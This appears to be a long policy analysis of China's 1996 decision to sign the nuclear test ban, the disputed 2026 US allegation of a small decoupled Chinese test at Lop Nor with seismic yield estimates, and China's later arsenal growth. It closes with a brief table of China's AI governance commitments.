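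| it cared about its standing | Signs when refusal would leave it alone | Gives way as it becomes isolated | Diplomats cite China's image and prevail over the military | Avoids blocking what most states want |
| its leaders thought a small force was enough | Prepares before foreign pressure builds up | Gives way on testing but protects its secrets | Leaders set modest requirements for the military | Accepts limits unless its ability to retaliate is in doubt |

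The timing counts against concern for international standing as the original cause. China's weapon designers began planning for a ban in 1986, four years before the last Soviet test and six before the last American one. China became conspicuous for testing only after the other nuclear powers had stopped. Its test programme better explains its later delay. The Acronym Institute, the disarmament group that Rebecca Johnson founded in Britain, says China resisted a treaty before 1996 because it wanted to go on testing.

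The concessions are harder to interpret, because most came when China was finishing its tests and was also the only country still testing. Gill and Medeiros point out that China dropped its main objections around early June 1996, when it announced that it had only one more test to conduct.

### The argument inside Beijing

Gill and Medeiros describe a "fractious debate" over whether to sign. Officers of the People's Liberation Army and people in the nuclear weapons complex accepted the idea of a treaty but said China was "not technically ready" for one and recommended further tests. They worried about China's ability to retaliate. If the United States one day deployed effective missile defences, China would have to get a small number of less advanced warheads past them without being able to test better ones.

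The Foreign Ministry led the other side, arguing that refusing to sign would damage China's reputation as a responsible great power and leave its diplomats less room for manoeuvre. It expected the treaty to help preserve the peaceful conditions that China's economy needed and to encourage further American and Russian nuclear cuts. It also argued that signing would show good faith under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, was especially active in presenting this case to military leaders.

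The ministry appealed to both standing and security. Diplomats trying to persuade generals will mention every benefit they can think of, so we can't tell from its list which argument worked. Gill and Medeiros add that the public record presents the decision as a matter of national interest and gives no sign that the leaders had adopted a more cooperative view of security.

The two sides did not divide simply by institution. Wu Xueqian, a former foreign minister, said in early 1996 that China would not sign unconditionally, and called the American demand for a ban on all nuclear explosions "unreasonable". He was probably thinking of peaceful explosions, since China had asked for the strictest rule on weapon tests. Zou Yunhua, the army officer on the Chinese delegation, had written two years earlier that a test ban was "an inevitable development". Sun Xiangli worked in the weapons complex but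 also saw reasons to sign, and Gill and Medeiros take much of their list of benefits from Sun's paper, *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*.

According to Gill and Medeiros, the leadership accepted the ministry's case and rejected the military's advice to continue testing. They read the praise for weapon scientists in the July 1996 moratorium statement as an attempt to reassure the side that had lost.

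The Foreign Ministry did not usually win such arguments. In 1988 China sold about 35 medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. Accounts differ on whether the ministry opposed the sale or only wanted to change it, but in the more recent one, senior officials overruled the ministry because they did not want to lose the money. The ministry did not have its own arms control department until autumn 1997, a year after China signed the test ban. The diplomats therefore probably did not simply have more influence than the army in 1996. It is more likely that the top leaders were already inclined to stop testing, and the ministry gave them good reasons to do it by treaty.

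### Was the military overruled?

In Lewis's account, the military was less unhappy. He thinks the leadership had approved a limited series of tests in advance and that the scientists completed it.

The two accounts rest on different kinds of evidence. Gill and Medeiros cite April 1997 interviews in Beijing as evidence of Sha's part in the debate, but diplomats had an obvious interest in describing the decision as their victory. Lewis relies on the designers' 1986 report, the pattern of the tests, and the February 1994 American memorandum that mentioned a Chinese plan to stop testing in 1996. These sources are better evidence of what China intended, but they do not show whether the armed forces were content with the plan.

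The accounts may also describe different moments. The leadership could have approved a fixed series of tests years earlier, and the laboratories could have asked for more as it ended. Gill and Medeiros suspect the leaders had decided in principle to sign by 1993 or earlier. They suggest the leaders may have expected to go on testing after 1996, either until the treaty took effect or under an exemption for peaceful explosions. If so, the military lost the prospect of further tests in the summer of 1996, when China declared its moratorium and settled for a clause on peaceful explosions that it could never expect to use.

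Internal documents could settle the question. The Central Committee's approval of the 1986 report might show whether it set a number of tests or an end date. Records of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, might show what the generals heard before China made its public promise in October 1993. The most useful documents would be a request from the laboratories in 1995 or 1996 for tests beyond the approved series and the leadership's answer. A refusal would show that Gill and Medeiros are right. Plans from those years to wind down the test site on schedule would support Lewis.

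Physical evidence might also help. If workers at Lop Nor had prepared shafts or tunnels for particular tests by July 1996 and never used them, the scientists had probably expected to continue testing. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a cautious government might prepare a site in case the treaty failed.

### Lewis's alternative

Most American scholars assumed that China's leaders watched the nuclear balance closely and valued every improvement in their weapons. This made the signature hard to explain, and many of them attributed it to China's concern for its image. Lewis compares this to the debate over Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s, when Western analysts disagreed about whether he had changed his view of Soviet security or only his tactics. Most writers on China thought its leaders had changed only their tactics.

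Lewis thinks they misunderstood what the leaders believed about deterrence. In his view, Chinese leaders cared most about whether a few of their weapons could survive an attack and reach their targets, and did not think it mattered much if a rival had ten times as many warheads, or more efficient ones. The missile programme of the 1980s and 1990s was meant to make China's force harder to destroy, and Lewis says China reduced the number of nuclear weapons it had deployed while it worked on their replacements.

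On this view, a country whose nuclear force can survive an attack gives up little by forgoing new designs. It may also gain, because an arms race is expensive and forces that are always ready to fire are dangerous in a crisis. China could keep its own missiles few and at low readiness, but it could limit what other countries built only by agreement. A treaty could also make nuclear war look less winnable, and so make it politically harder to threaten one.

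Lewis thinks China's leaders expected the test ban to make it harder for India and others to develop thermonuclear weapons, and to partly reassure China that the United States did not plan to use its nuclear superiority for coercion. Chinese experts knew the reassurance was limited. Liu Huaqiu, an arms control specialist, wrote that the treaty "would have more political than military significance".

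Some Chinese testimony supports this reading. The designers argued in 1986 that American and Soviet warheads were already close to their theoretical limits and needed no further development. Zou's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* traces the decision partly to China's policy of self-defence and no first use. In a passage Lewis quotes, Zou reasons that a country with this policy doesn't need many kinds of nuclear weapon, and so doesn't need many tests. Lewis counts six reasons for signing in Zou's study, and China's image is only one of them.

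He also sees support in the quarrel over inspections. China nearly rejected the treaty over whether an inspection should need 26 or 30 votes. He argues that a government signing under duress would hardly have taken that risk, while one that wanted the treaty but feared spying might have. The higher threshold would not have helped China cheat in any militarily significant way. Holdren's panel at the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the right to demand an inspection deters violations even if nobody uses it. Some analysts thought less than one visit a year would clear up suspicious signals from Russian test sites.

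Johnston says China had already accepted the core of the treaty and was only bargaining over verification. That dispute does not rule out his explanation. Many other governments shared China's suspicion of the American proposals, so China could hold out on verification without becoming isolated.

Lewis is less convincing when he argues that a moratorium would have relieved most of the pressure on China, so it must have wanted the treaty for its own sake. The General Assembly's vote on the deadline had shown that China would still be at odds with nearly every other country if it stopped testing but refused to sign.

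Chinese specialists anticipated foreign pressure over nuclear testing. Shen Dingli (1993), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in *克林顿政府对中国核试验可能产生的影响* ("The Possible Influence of the Clinton Administration on China's Nuclear Tests") that American support for a ban, together with the demands of non-nuclear states, could affect China's testing. He also discussed how China might respond. His article does not reveal what the leadership thought, but Chinese experts clearly took foreign opinion seriously.

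Lewis complains that Johnston's theory is hard to disprove, but so is his own. He infers the leaders' belief in a small force largely from how small the force was, then uses that belief to explain why they accepted limits on it. Technical difficulties or a lack of money could also have kept the arsenal small.

Lewis answers this partly by looking at later events. In the 1990s Johnston found Chinese strategists writing about "limited deterrence", a doctrine for fighting a limited nuclear war that would have required two or three times as many weapons. When Lewis finished his study in 2004, China had not begun such an expansion, and outsiders saw no sign that it had resumed producing plutonium for weapons. China has since enlarged its arsenal quickly. Lewis may still be right that the leaders of 1996 were satisfied with a small force, but if so, that satisfaction did not last.

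The disagreement affects how other governments should deal with China. If China signs arms control treaties only under pressure, they should apply more pressure. If its leaders want limits that make them safer, Lewis argues, other governments will achieve more by offering fair terms and reassurance.

### The treaty that China held up

The closest comparison with the test ban is the fissile material cut-off treaty, a proposed ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. It was a leading item on the agenda of the same Conference on Disarmament and had the same audience. Like the test ban, it would have restricted China's freedom to rebuild its arsenal in return for better security and reputation. Johnston compared the two in 1997 and thought China would have preferred to avoid both negotiations but stayed in them because leaving would damage its image.

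In January 1999 the American defence secretary, William Cohen, announced that his government would seek $6.6 billion over six years to deploy a national missile defence. In March China's ambassador in Geneva, Li Changhe, demanded that the Conference also negotiate a treaty banning weapons in outer space. About two weeks later President Jiang Zemin came to Geneva and condemned the American plans. Because the Conference works by consensus, China could block talks on fissile material until it got talks on space as well.

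That June the Algerian ambassador, Mohamed-Salah Dembri, proposed that the Conference negotiate on fissile material but only discuss space and nuclear disarmament. China wanted negotiations on space too, and the United States refused. In August 2000 Celso Amorim of Brazil suggested adding a declaration that the Conference existed to negotiate disarmament. The American ambassador eventually received permission to accept this, but China insisted that the mandate for the space talks include the word "negotiate," which one American participant told Lewis was the only point in dispute.

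China then softened its position. In 2001 it proposed that the talks on space cover several issues, "including the possibility of negotiations". The George W. Bush administration did not accept this. In 2003 China went further and agreed to a compromise from the Belgian ambassador, Jean Lint. The United States responded by reviewing its own policy, and in August 2004 it said it would support a cut-off treaty only if it had no provisions for verification. Lewis holds the United States solely responsible for the deadlock from then on.

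China's conduct does not fit the idea that it accepts limits on work it has finished. It had stopped making plutonium for weapons around 1990 and, according to Lewis, had enough for the modernisation that American intelligence expected. A ban on future production should therefore have been easy to accept. But the amount of plutonium China needed depended on the number of warheads required to get past American defences. Once the United States planned to deploy such defences, China could no longer be sure it had enough.

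The case is also hard to explain with Johnston's theory. From 1998 to 2003, only China and the United States rejected proposed programmes of work, so China risked being blamed for paralysing a forum that many developing countries valued. Johnston's theory suggests that a country so worried about its image would have given way much sooner.

However, China could defend its position more easily than it could during the test ban talks. It had not promised to conclude a cut-off treaty by a particular year, and delaying the start of talks attracts less attention than refusing to sign a finished text. China was also asking for measures to prevent an arms race in space, which the General Assembly regularly called for with almost no votes against. It offered amendments and, in 2002, issued a working paper with Russia and five other countries. It could therefore tell developing countries that it wanted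 more arms control and that the Americans were refusing.

A security explanation fits the case best. China would limit its ability to build more warheads only if the United States limited its ability to stop them. Sun suggested this in 1997 in *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, writing that China could do more for arms control if the major powers cut their arsenals further, all nuclear powers promised no first use and the limits on missile defence held. The timing of China's later compromises also supports this explanation. China relaxed its demand in June 2002, just after the United States and Russia agreed in the Moscow Treaty to reduce their deployed strategic warheads.

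We would also expect this if Lewis is right about the leaders' beliefs. A state content with a few surviving warheads can ignore many differences between its weapons and a rival's, but not a system that might shoot down those few.

### Other treaties China joined or refused

The other cases are less similar to the test ban, but together they show when China tends to accept a limit.

| Agreement | What China did | What it would give up | What other major powers did |
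|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed in 1993, ratified in 1997 | Any chemical weapons | The United States and Russia joined |
| Test ban | Signed in 1996 | Testing of new warheads | The rest of the P5 signed, India refused |
| Landmine ban | Did not sign | Anti-personnel mines | The United States, Russia and India stayed out |
| Fissile material cut-off | Held up talks from 1999 to 2003 | New plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons | The United States wanted these talks but refused negotiations on space |
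| US–Russian reductions | Stayed out | Part of a small arsenal | Two powers with far larger arsenals took part |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | Boycotted the talks in 2017 | Its whole arsenal | All the other nuclear powers stayed out |

Gill and Medeiros describe the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997, as the second time China accepted verifiable limits on its own weapons. The convention's rules for challenge inspections resemble those China resisted in the test ban talks. If one member suspects another of cheating, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. China was willing to accept intrusive inspections in principle, so its objections in 1996 probably had more to do with protecting nuclear secrets.

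China had material reasons to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it, and it obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army left in China during the Second World War. The two other largest military powers were also giving up their chemical weapons. Security and economic gain therefore explain China's decision to join better than social pressure does, although China also avoided the embarrassment of staying out.

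Over 120 countries signed the landmine ban of 1997, including many developing countries. China cared about the developing countries' opinion but did not sign. It had long land borders to defend, and the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan did not sign either. Johnston can explain the refusal by saying that the criticism was weak. A security explanation works equally well, since the treaty would have taken mines away from China's army and left its most powerful neighbours free to use them.

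China's record on nuclear arms reductions counts against the theory of rhetorical coercion, since China did not feel bound by its public commitment and raised its demands. Gill and Medeiros report that in the early 1980s it said it would consider joining arms control talks after the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988, when Washington and Moscow were negotiating cuts of roughly that size in their long-range weapons, it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions instead.

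The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which matched China's oldest disarmament demand, is an even clearer example. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that did not vote against starting the talks, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called their purposes "fundamentally in line" with China's own goal. China then boycotted the talks. Its leaders were willing to make some effort to appear consistent, but not to give up their deterrent for it.

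China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban, which its main rivals also accepted and which left it able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. It refused the bans on landmines and nuclear weapons, as did those rivals. This pattern favours the security explanation, but it also fits concern for standing, because a state that refuses alongside other great powers is hardly isolated. The fissile material talks are a better test of the two explanations, and in those talks China put security first.

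In the 1990s the United States used sanctions and offers of nuclear cooperation to bargain for Chinese limits on missile and nuclear sales to Iran. Gill and Medeiros report that China gave several of its assurances privately and later interpreted some of them narrowly enough to continue related trade. Unlike these bargained concessions, the test ban was a public commitment to the whole world.

### How the causes fit together

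The best explanation combines several causes, each accounting for a different part of the decision. China was able to stop testing in 1996 because it had finished its new warheads. If the new designs had failed, the leadership would probably have delayed the treaty or withheld its signature. But finishing the warheads doesn't by itself explain why China signed, since it could have stopped testing without signing. In 1999 it refused to start talks on limiting plutonium production, although it was no longer producing any.

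The leaders' view of deterrence explains why they were satisfied with so few new designs. Weapon scientists could always have found something else worth testing, and the armed forces reportedly wanted to continue, so the leaders had to decide that what they could learn from more tests mattered little. Lewis gives the most plausible account of why they decided this, although he has to infer their beliefs mostly from their actions.

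American and Russian participation made a treaty better for China than a moratorium alone, because the treaty also made it harder for the countries with the two largest arsenals to develop new warheads. China's record suggests it would not have signed if both had stayed out. Money seems to have mattered least. Japan's aid cuts may have influenced individual tests, but they came after China had planned to stop.

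Concern for its international standing probably made the treaty more attractive to China. The security gains were real but modest, while refusing to sign would have done immediate diplomatic harm, particularly to a country that was then the only declared nuclear power in the Third World, as Zou notes in *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. She also writes that the world was watching China's stance. The Foreign Ministry could make this argument effectively because military leaders already had most of what they needed. It would have had much more difficulty if the new warhead had been unfinished or the United States had been about to deploy missile defences.

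There is good evidence that China planned to end testing, including American documents from the time, Chinese forecasts and the tests themselves. It is less certain that China's leaders thought a small nuclear force was enough. The least certain judgement is how much security mattered relative to standing in the final decision, because it depends mainly on interviews that Johnston and Lewis interpret differently.

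China has not released the leadership's records of the decision, and participants' memories can only partly replace them. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (Heilmann 2016), Heilmann listed the test ban among the subjects she wanted to discuss, and Sha called the 1990s the "Golden Age" of arms control. Sha is one of the best-placed witnesses, but he had argued for the treaty in Beijing and was not one of the leaders who decided.

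## Has China kept to the limit since 1996?

China has acknowledged no nuclear explosion since July 1996. On the thirtieth anniversary of its moratorium, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) praised "three decades of continuous observance". The newspaper is state-owned, but nobody seriously claims that China has repeated the large underground tests of the 1990s, which seismic stations easily detected. The dispute is about explosions small enough for the monitoring network to miss. China has still not ratified the treaty.

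### Why China has not ratified

The US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 gave China a reason to delay ratification. Sha, who had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, wrote in 2014 that he thought China's legislature was hesitating because the Senate had voted against the treaty and the George W. Bush administration had refused to seek ratification. He concluded that Washington wanted to preserve its nuclear superiority. He also wrote that China would "definitely follow" if the United States ratified.

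He gave this as his personal conviction, and it remains untested because the United States has never ratified. The treaty does not require China to wait for the United States, and Britain and France ratified without waiting. China's ratification alone would not bring inspectors to its test site at Lop Nor, because the treaty cannot take effect until India, Pakistan, North Korea and others also ratify. China would therefore lose little by ratifying first, but waiting does it little harm. A state that has only signed can leave more easily than one that has ratified, and China can blame Washington for the delay.

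In 2023 Russia withdrew its 2000 ratification of the treaty. Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, explains that Moscow wanted to be on an equal footing with the United States. China and the United States had been the only P5 members that had not ratified, so Russia's withdrawal made China's position less conspicuous. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, recalls the expectation that American ratification would lead other holdouts to ratify one after another, and fears that a return to testing could spread in the same way.

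China has taken part in the treaty's monitoring system, though slowly. The treaty assigns it 11 stations and a laboratory, and the CTBTO certified the first station, in Lanzhou, only in December 2016. Certified stations send their data to Vienna. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, reports that the US State Department's 2020 compliance report described China as blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

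Good cooperation on monitoring does not indicate whether a country will ratify the treaty. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia hosts 32 of the monitoring network's 337 facilities. Russia finished the last of its facilities in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification.

### The accusation of February 2026

American suspicions go back to at least August 2019, when the State Department reported that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". The department did not call this a violation of the test ban (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

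Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, went further in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had expired the day before. The American delegation circulated the speech in its *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*. DiNanno said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He said it had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic signal. He dated one test to 22 June 2020 but did not state its yield.

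Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released some of the evidence at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He placed it at Lop Nor, about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from the station. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. He was slightly more cautious before the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February, calling it "a probable explosion", according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

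The CTBTO had answered DiNanno on the day of his speech. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd said that the monitoring system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on 22 June 2020, and that later analysis had not changed this finding. He put the system's detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. In an October 2025 statement with the same title, he had said that the system "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere".

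On 17 February Floyd added that the system had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below the threshold, so the data could not establish their cause with confidence. Osugi finds it hard to understand why the organisation waited to mention them. The two statements are compatible, since a signal can exist without showing the features of a nuclear test, but the first sounded more reassuring than the data justified.

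China relied on that first statement. *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports an interview of 11 February in which Ambassador Li Song said that Floyd's finding "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless. The finding does not demonstrate this, because the network is not designed to identify explosions this small. Li also accused Washington of inventing a pretext for its own tests. After the second CTBTO statement, China's ambassador in Geneva repeated the denial and said that China had never done anything to violate the treaty.

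### A weak signal from one station

Seismologists tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing compressional and shear waves. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards, which produces strong compressional waves. An earthquake occurs when rock slips along a fault, which usually produces relatively stronger shear waves.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, examined the 2020 signal and found strong compressional waves, as expected from an explosion. But an earthquake can look similar, especially when only one good station has recorded it. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology work, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" and could neither confirm nor rule out a nuclear test.

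The location is uncertain too. From a single station, seismologists estimate the direction from how the waves arrive and the distance from the delay between the compressional and shear waves. At 720 kilometres, an error of five degrees in the direction moves the estimated source by about 63 kilometres. According to Osugi, the CTBTO's approximate coordinates put both events more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Yeaw and Rombach place the source at Lop Nor itself.

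Rombach thinks the double signal strengthens the case against China. An explosion in a cavity can make the cavity collapse, and the collapse would produce a second signal shortly afterwards. The CTBTO's coordinates do not fit this well, because they put the two events about 60 kilometres apart. The coordinates may be too rough to rule out a collapse, but then they cannot show that the two events happened in the same place either. Rombach also calls both events explosions, whereas Floyd called them only seismic events and Yeaw spoke of a single explosion.

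Satellite images do not show whether the alleged test took place. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They caution that China could have used another part of the site, or that a test in these tunnels might have left no visible trace. Nobody has publicly reported radioactive gas or particles from the event, which would be the most direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

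The American government may have better evidence than it has published, which outsiders cannot judge. United24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* relays a *Washington Post* report of March 2026 that US intelligence agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests in recent years. Intercepted communications or a source inside the programme could justify that belief even if the seismic record is weak. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in its *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026) that there was still no independent confirmation.

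### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion with a formula of this form:

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. The constants a and b depend on the rock and on how well it carries seismic waves. For explosions packed tightly into hard rock at the old Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, seismologists commonly use 4.45 and 0.75. For the signal of June 2020, these values give:

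2.75 = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 ≈ −2.27

Y ≈ 0.0054 kilotons, or about 5.4 tonnes of TNT

The constants come from much larger explosions at a different site, so the result is only approximate. But it agrees with estimates by people who had the recordings. NORSAR gave a range of 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi, and Rombach reports a State Department estimate of 10 tonnes.

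A yield of 5.4 tonnes is about 1 percent of the CTBTO's 500-tonne threshold. By the same formula, an explosion of 500 tonnes in hard rock would register at about magnitude 4.2 and shake the ground about 30 times as strongly. China's tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), a Californian earthquake and tsunami group.

These yields apply if the explosive was in close contact with the rock. In an ordinary underground test, the explosion crushes and melts the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls. If the pressure on the walls is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back, and much less energy turns into seismic waves.

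Liang takes the size of this effect from a 2012 report by the National Academy of Sciences. The strongest decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 70. The report's estimate for rock is a factor of only 20 to 40. We multiply the apparent yield by these factors to find the yield that a decoupled shot could have hidden.

| Apparent yield | Real yield in rock (factor 20–40) | Real yield in salt (factor 70) |
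|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes (NORSAR, lowest) | 60–120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 5.4 tonnes (formula above) | 108–216 tonnes | 378 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes (State Department) | 200–400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes (NORSAR, highest) | 300–600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The figures for rock are probably the relevant ones, because Liang notes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, however, think the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake.

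DiNanno's accusation is therefore physically possible. A decoupled explosion of one or two hundred tonnes in rock could have produced the recorded signal, but so could a few tonnes of conventional explosive in solid rock or a small earthquake. The calculation cannot establish which of these occurred.

Rombach overlooks this difficulty when he argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion because permitted experiments are much less powerful. The yield is that high only if the explosion was decoupled. If it wasn't, the same signal corresponds to about 10 tonnes, which conventional explosives could easily produce.

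Decoupling also has practical limits. In theory, a factor of 20 would bring a 10-kiloton explosion down to the 500-tonne threshold, but the cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield, and a state would have to dig it deep underground and dispose of the rock unnoticed. The National Academy of Sciences' 2012 report also found that a tester could not be sure in advance how much decoupling to expect, which it called "a difficult technical challenge". China could not have hidden tests like those of the early 1990s, some of which exceeded 100 kilotons.

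### What a small test would be good for

The value of a secret test depends on its size. According to the 2012 report, explosions of less than 100 tonnes could help with safety and with developing simple, low-yield fission weapons. With tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton, a country could improve its implosion designs and prove some compact weapons. If the June 2020 event was a decoupled nuclear test, most estimates for rock put its yield in this more useful range.

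Rombach considers a warhead design test the most plausible explanation. China could use the results to check its computer models and to develop small battlefield weapons, which would give it more options against the United States in a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, which Rodgers and Bermudez quote, says China is "probably" seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons.

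Rodgers and Bermudez consider three other possibilities. China might have been studying how to recognise another country's decoupled test, or checking whether a warhead would be safe in an accident. Or such a safety test might have released far more energy than planned. Rombach thinks a yield of several hundred tonnes is too high for a safety test, but an American one in December 1957 unexpectedly yielded 500 tonnes. He accepts that a safety test may have gone wrong, but only if there was a single event.

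Any nuclear explosion would have broken the zero-yield rule, but an accident during a safety test and a hidden programme to develop new warheads would imply quite different things about Chinese policy.

### Activity at Lop Nor

China has been building at its test site for years. Rombach describes satellite images from 2020 to 2024 that show new roads, power lines, stores for high explosives and a good deal of tunnelling. Analysts have also seen vertical boreholes deep enough to raise suspicions about larger tests.

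None of this proves that China has broken the rule. Subcritical experiments, which the treaty permits, also need tunnels, explosives and measuring cables. The United States has carried out 34 of them in Nevada since its moratorium began, by Rombach's count, and plans to hold three a year by the end of the decade. Analysts have seen similar construction at the American and Russian sites.

The three governments differ in what they let others see. The Biden administration invited observers from the rest of the P5 to Nevada, but China and Russia declined. Yeaw complained that China had refused to let anyone place seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as the United States permits near its own site. A few such stations would locate a small event much better than a single one 720 kilometres away. China has military reasons for secrecy, as it did when it resisted the American inspection proposals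 in 1996. But it could disprove the accusation more convincingly by accepting the stations than by repeating its denial.

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have requested an on-site inspection. Inspectors could have looked for radioactive gases seeping through the rock, but most of these decay within weeks or months, so a visit now would find much less. In November 2026 the CTBTO was rehearsing an inspection in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, but it can't carry out a real one until the treaty is in force.

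Osugi mentions a simpler measure in the treaty, under which states would voluntarily give notice of any chemical explosion above 300 tonnes. This would help little in a case like the June 2020 signal, because a conventional explosion that produced it would have been far smaller.

The United States is also trying to improve its own ability to detect low-yield nuclear blasts. It set off conventional explosives underground for this purpose on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test.

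### The American order to test

On 30 October 2025, three months before the accusation, President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories and the Nevada site, soon said the tests would not include nuclear explosions.

That did not end the uncertainty. DiNanno said in his February speech that the president had meant Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria. Yeaw said the same month that "equal basis" did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and told his audience to look to China and Russia for the standard. If the United States believes that both countries conduct small nuclear explosions, an equal basis could mean doing the same. The accusation might also matter in American law because, as Rombach notes, a Chinese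 test could trigger the escape clause in the 1992 moratorium.

China calls the accusation a pretext, and the timing makes that suspicion understandable. But the State Department had already raised its concerns in 2019, six years before Trump's order, and the accusation could still be true even if the motive for publishing it was political.

By mid-November 2026 the United States had not announced any nuclear explosion. Rombach cites a Clinton-era directive that put the preparation time at six to ten months for a basic test with few instruments, two to three years for a fully instrumented one, and up to five years for tests for a new weapon.

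Russia has linked its conduct to America's. Soon after Trump's order, its defence minister, Andrei Belousov, proposed preparing for tests and said that Russia could hold them at short notice on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*, reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna, promised in November 2026 that Russia would take "proportionate" countermeasures if any other state tested. Ulyanov thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

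China has asked the United States to renew the P5's commitment to a moratorium on testing. The request suits China's diplomacy but may not serve its weapon scientists. According to Rombach, most experts share Kulacki's view that China would learn the most if everyone resumed testing. Rombach thinks the United States would have the most to lose. Kimball warns that an American test would probably lead other countries to test.

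### More warheads without new designs

The test ban has not kept China's arsenal small. China had warheads in the low hundreds when it signed, and most of the growth has come since 2020. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, wrote in February 2026 that the stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600, and that it would pass 1,000 by 2030. Rombach gives a higher starting figure of 300 but agrees on the present total, and he cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. DiNanno pointed to three new fields of missile silos, which became public in 2021.

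Some American officials go beyond these figures. Yeaw said that China might reach parity with the United States within four or five years. The United States still has several thousand warheads, so his claim is hard to reconcile with a forecast of just over 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030, unless he was comparing only some categories of weapon. China's ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, replied that the two arsenals were not on the same scale and that demands for three-way arms talks were "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible".

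China did not need new tests for this expansion, because it could build more copies of the warheads it had proven by 1996 and put them on newer missiles. The supply of plutonium and enriched uranium limits the size of the arsenal more directly, and DiNanno claims that Russia is now helping China produce more of this material.

This suggests that the ban hurt China less than its military feared in 1996. Officers had worried about getting past American missile defences without better warheads, but a country can also overcome a defence by firing more missiles and warheads than the defence can intercept. That was more expensive than a better warhead, and China could perhaps hardly have afforded it in 1996.

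If China tested in secret in 2020, someone in authority was willing to risk the country's reputation to regain a little of its ability to confirm that new warheads work. Otherwise, China has more than doubled its arsenal while its scientists have had only the results of 45 tests to work with for thirty years.

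## What limits on AI has China accepted or refused so far?

No treaty prohibits China from building, training or using any particular kind of AI system. Since 2023 China has endorsed summit declarations, co-sponsored United Nations resolutions and agreed on general principles with the United States. These are political statements that are not legally binding, though a government that ignores one may lose face. In 2026 China also signed and ratified a treaty on AI, but the treaty sets up an organisation and does not restrict the technology.

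| Date | Commitment | Form | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | Summit declaration | Nothing specific |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement by two presidents | AI in launch decisions |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Policy document | Nothing specific |
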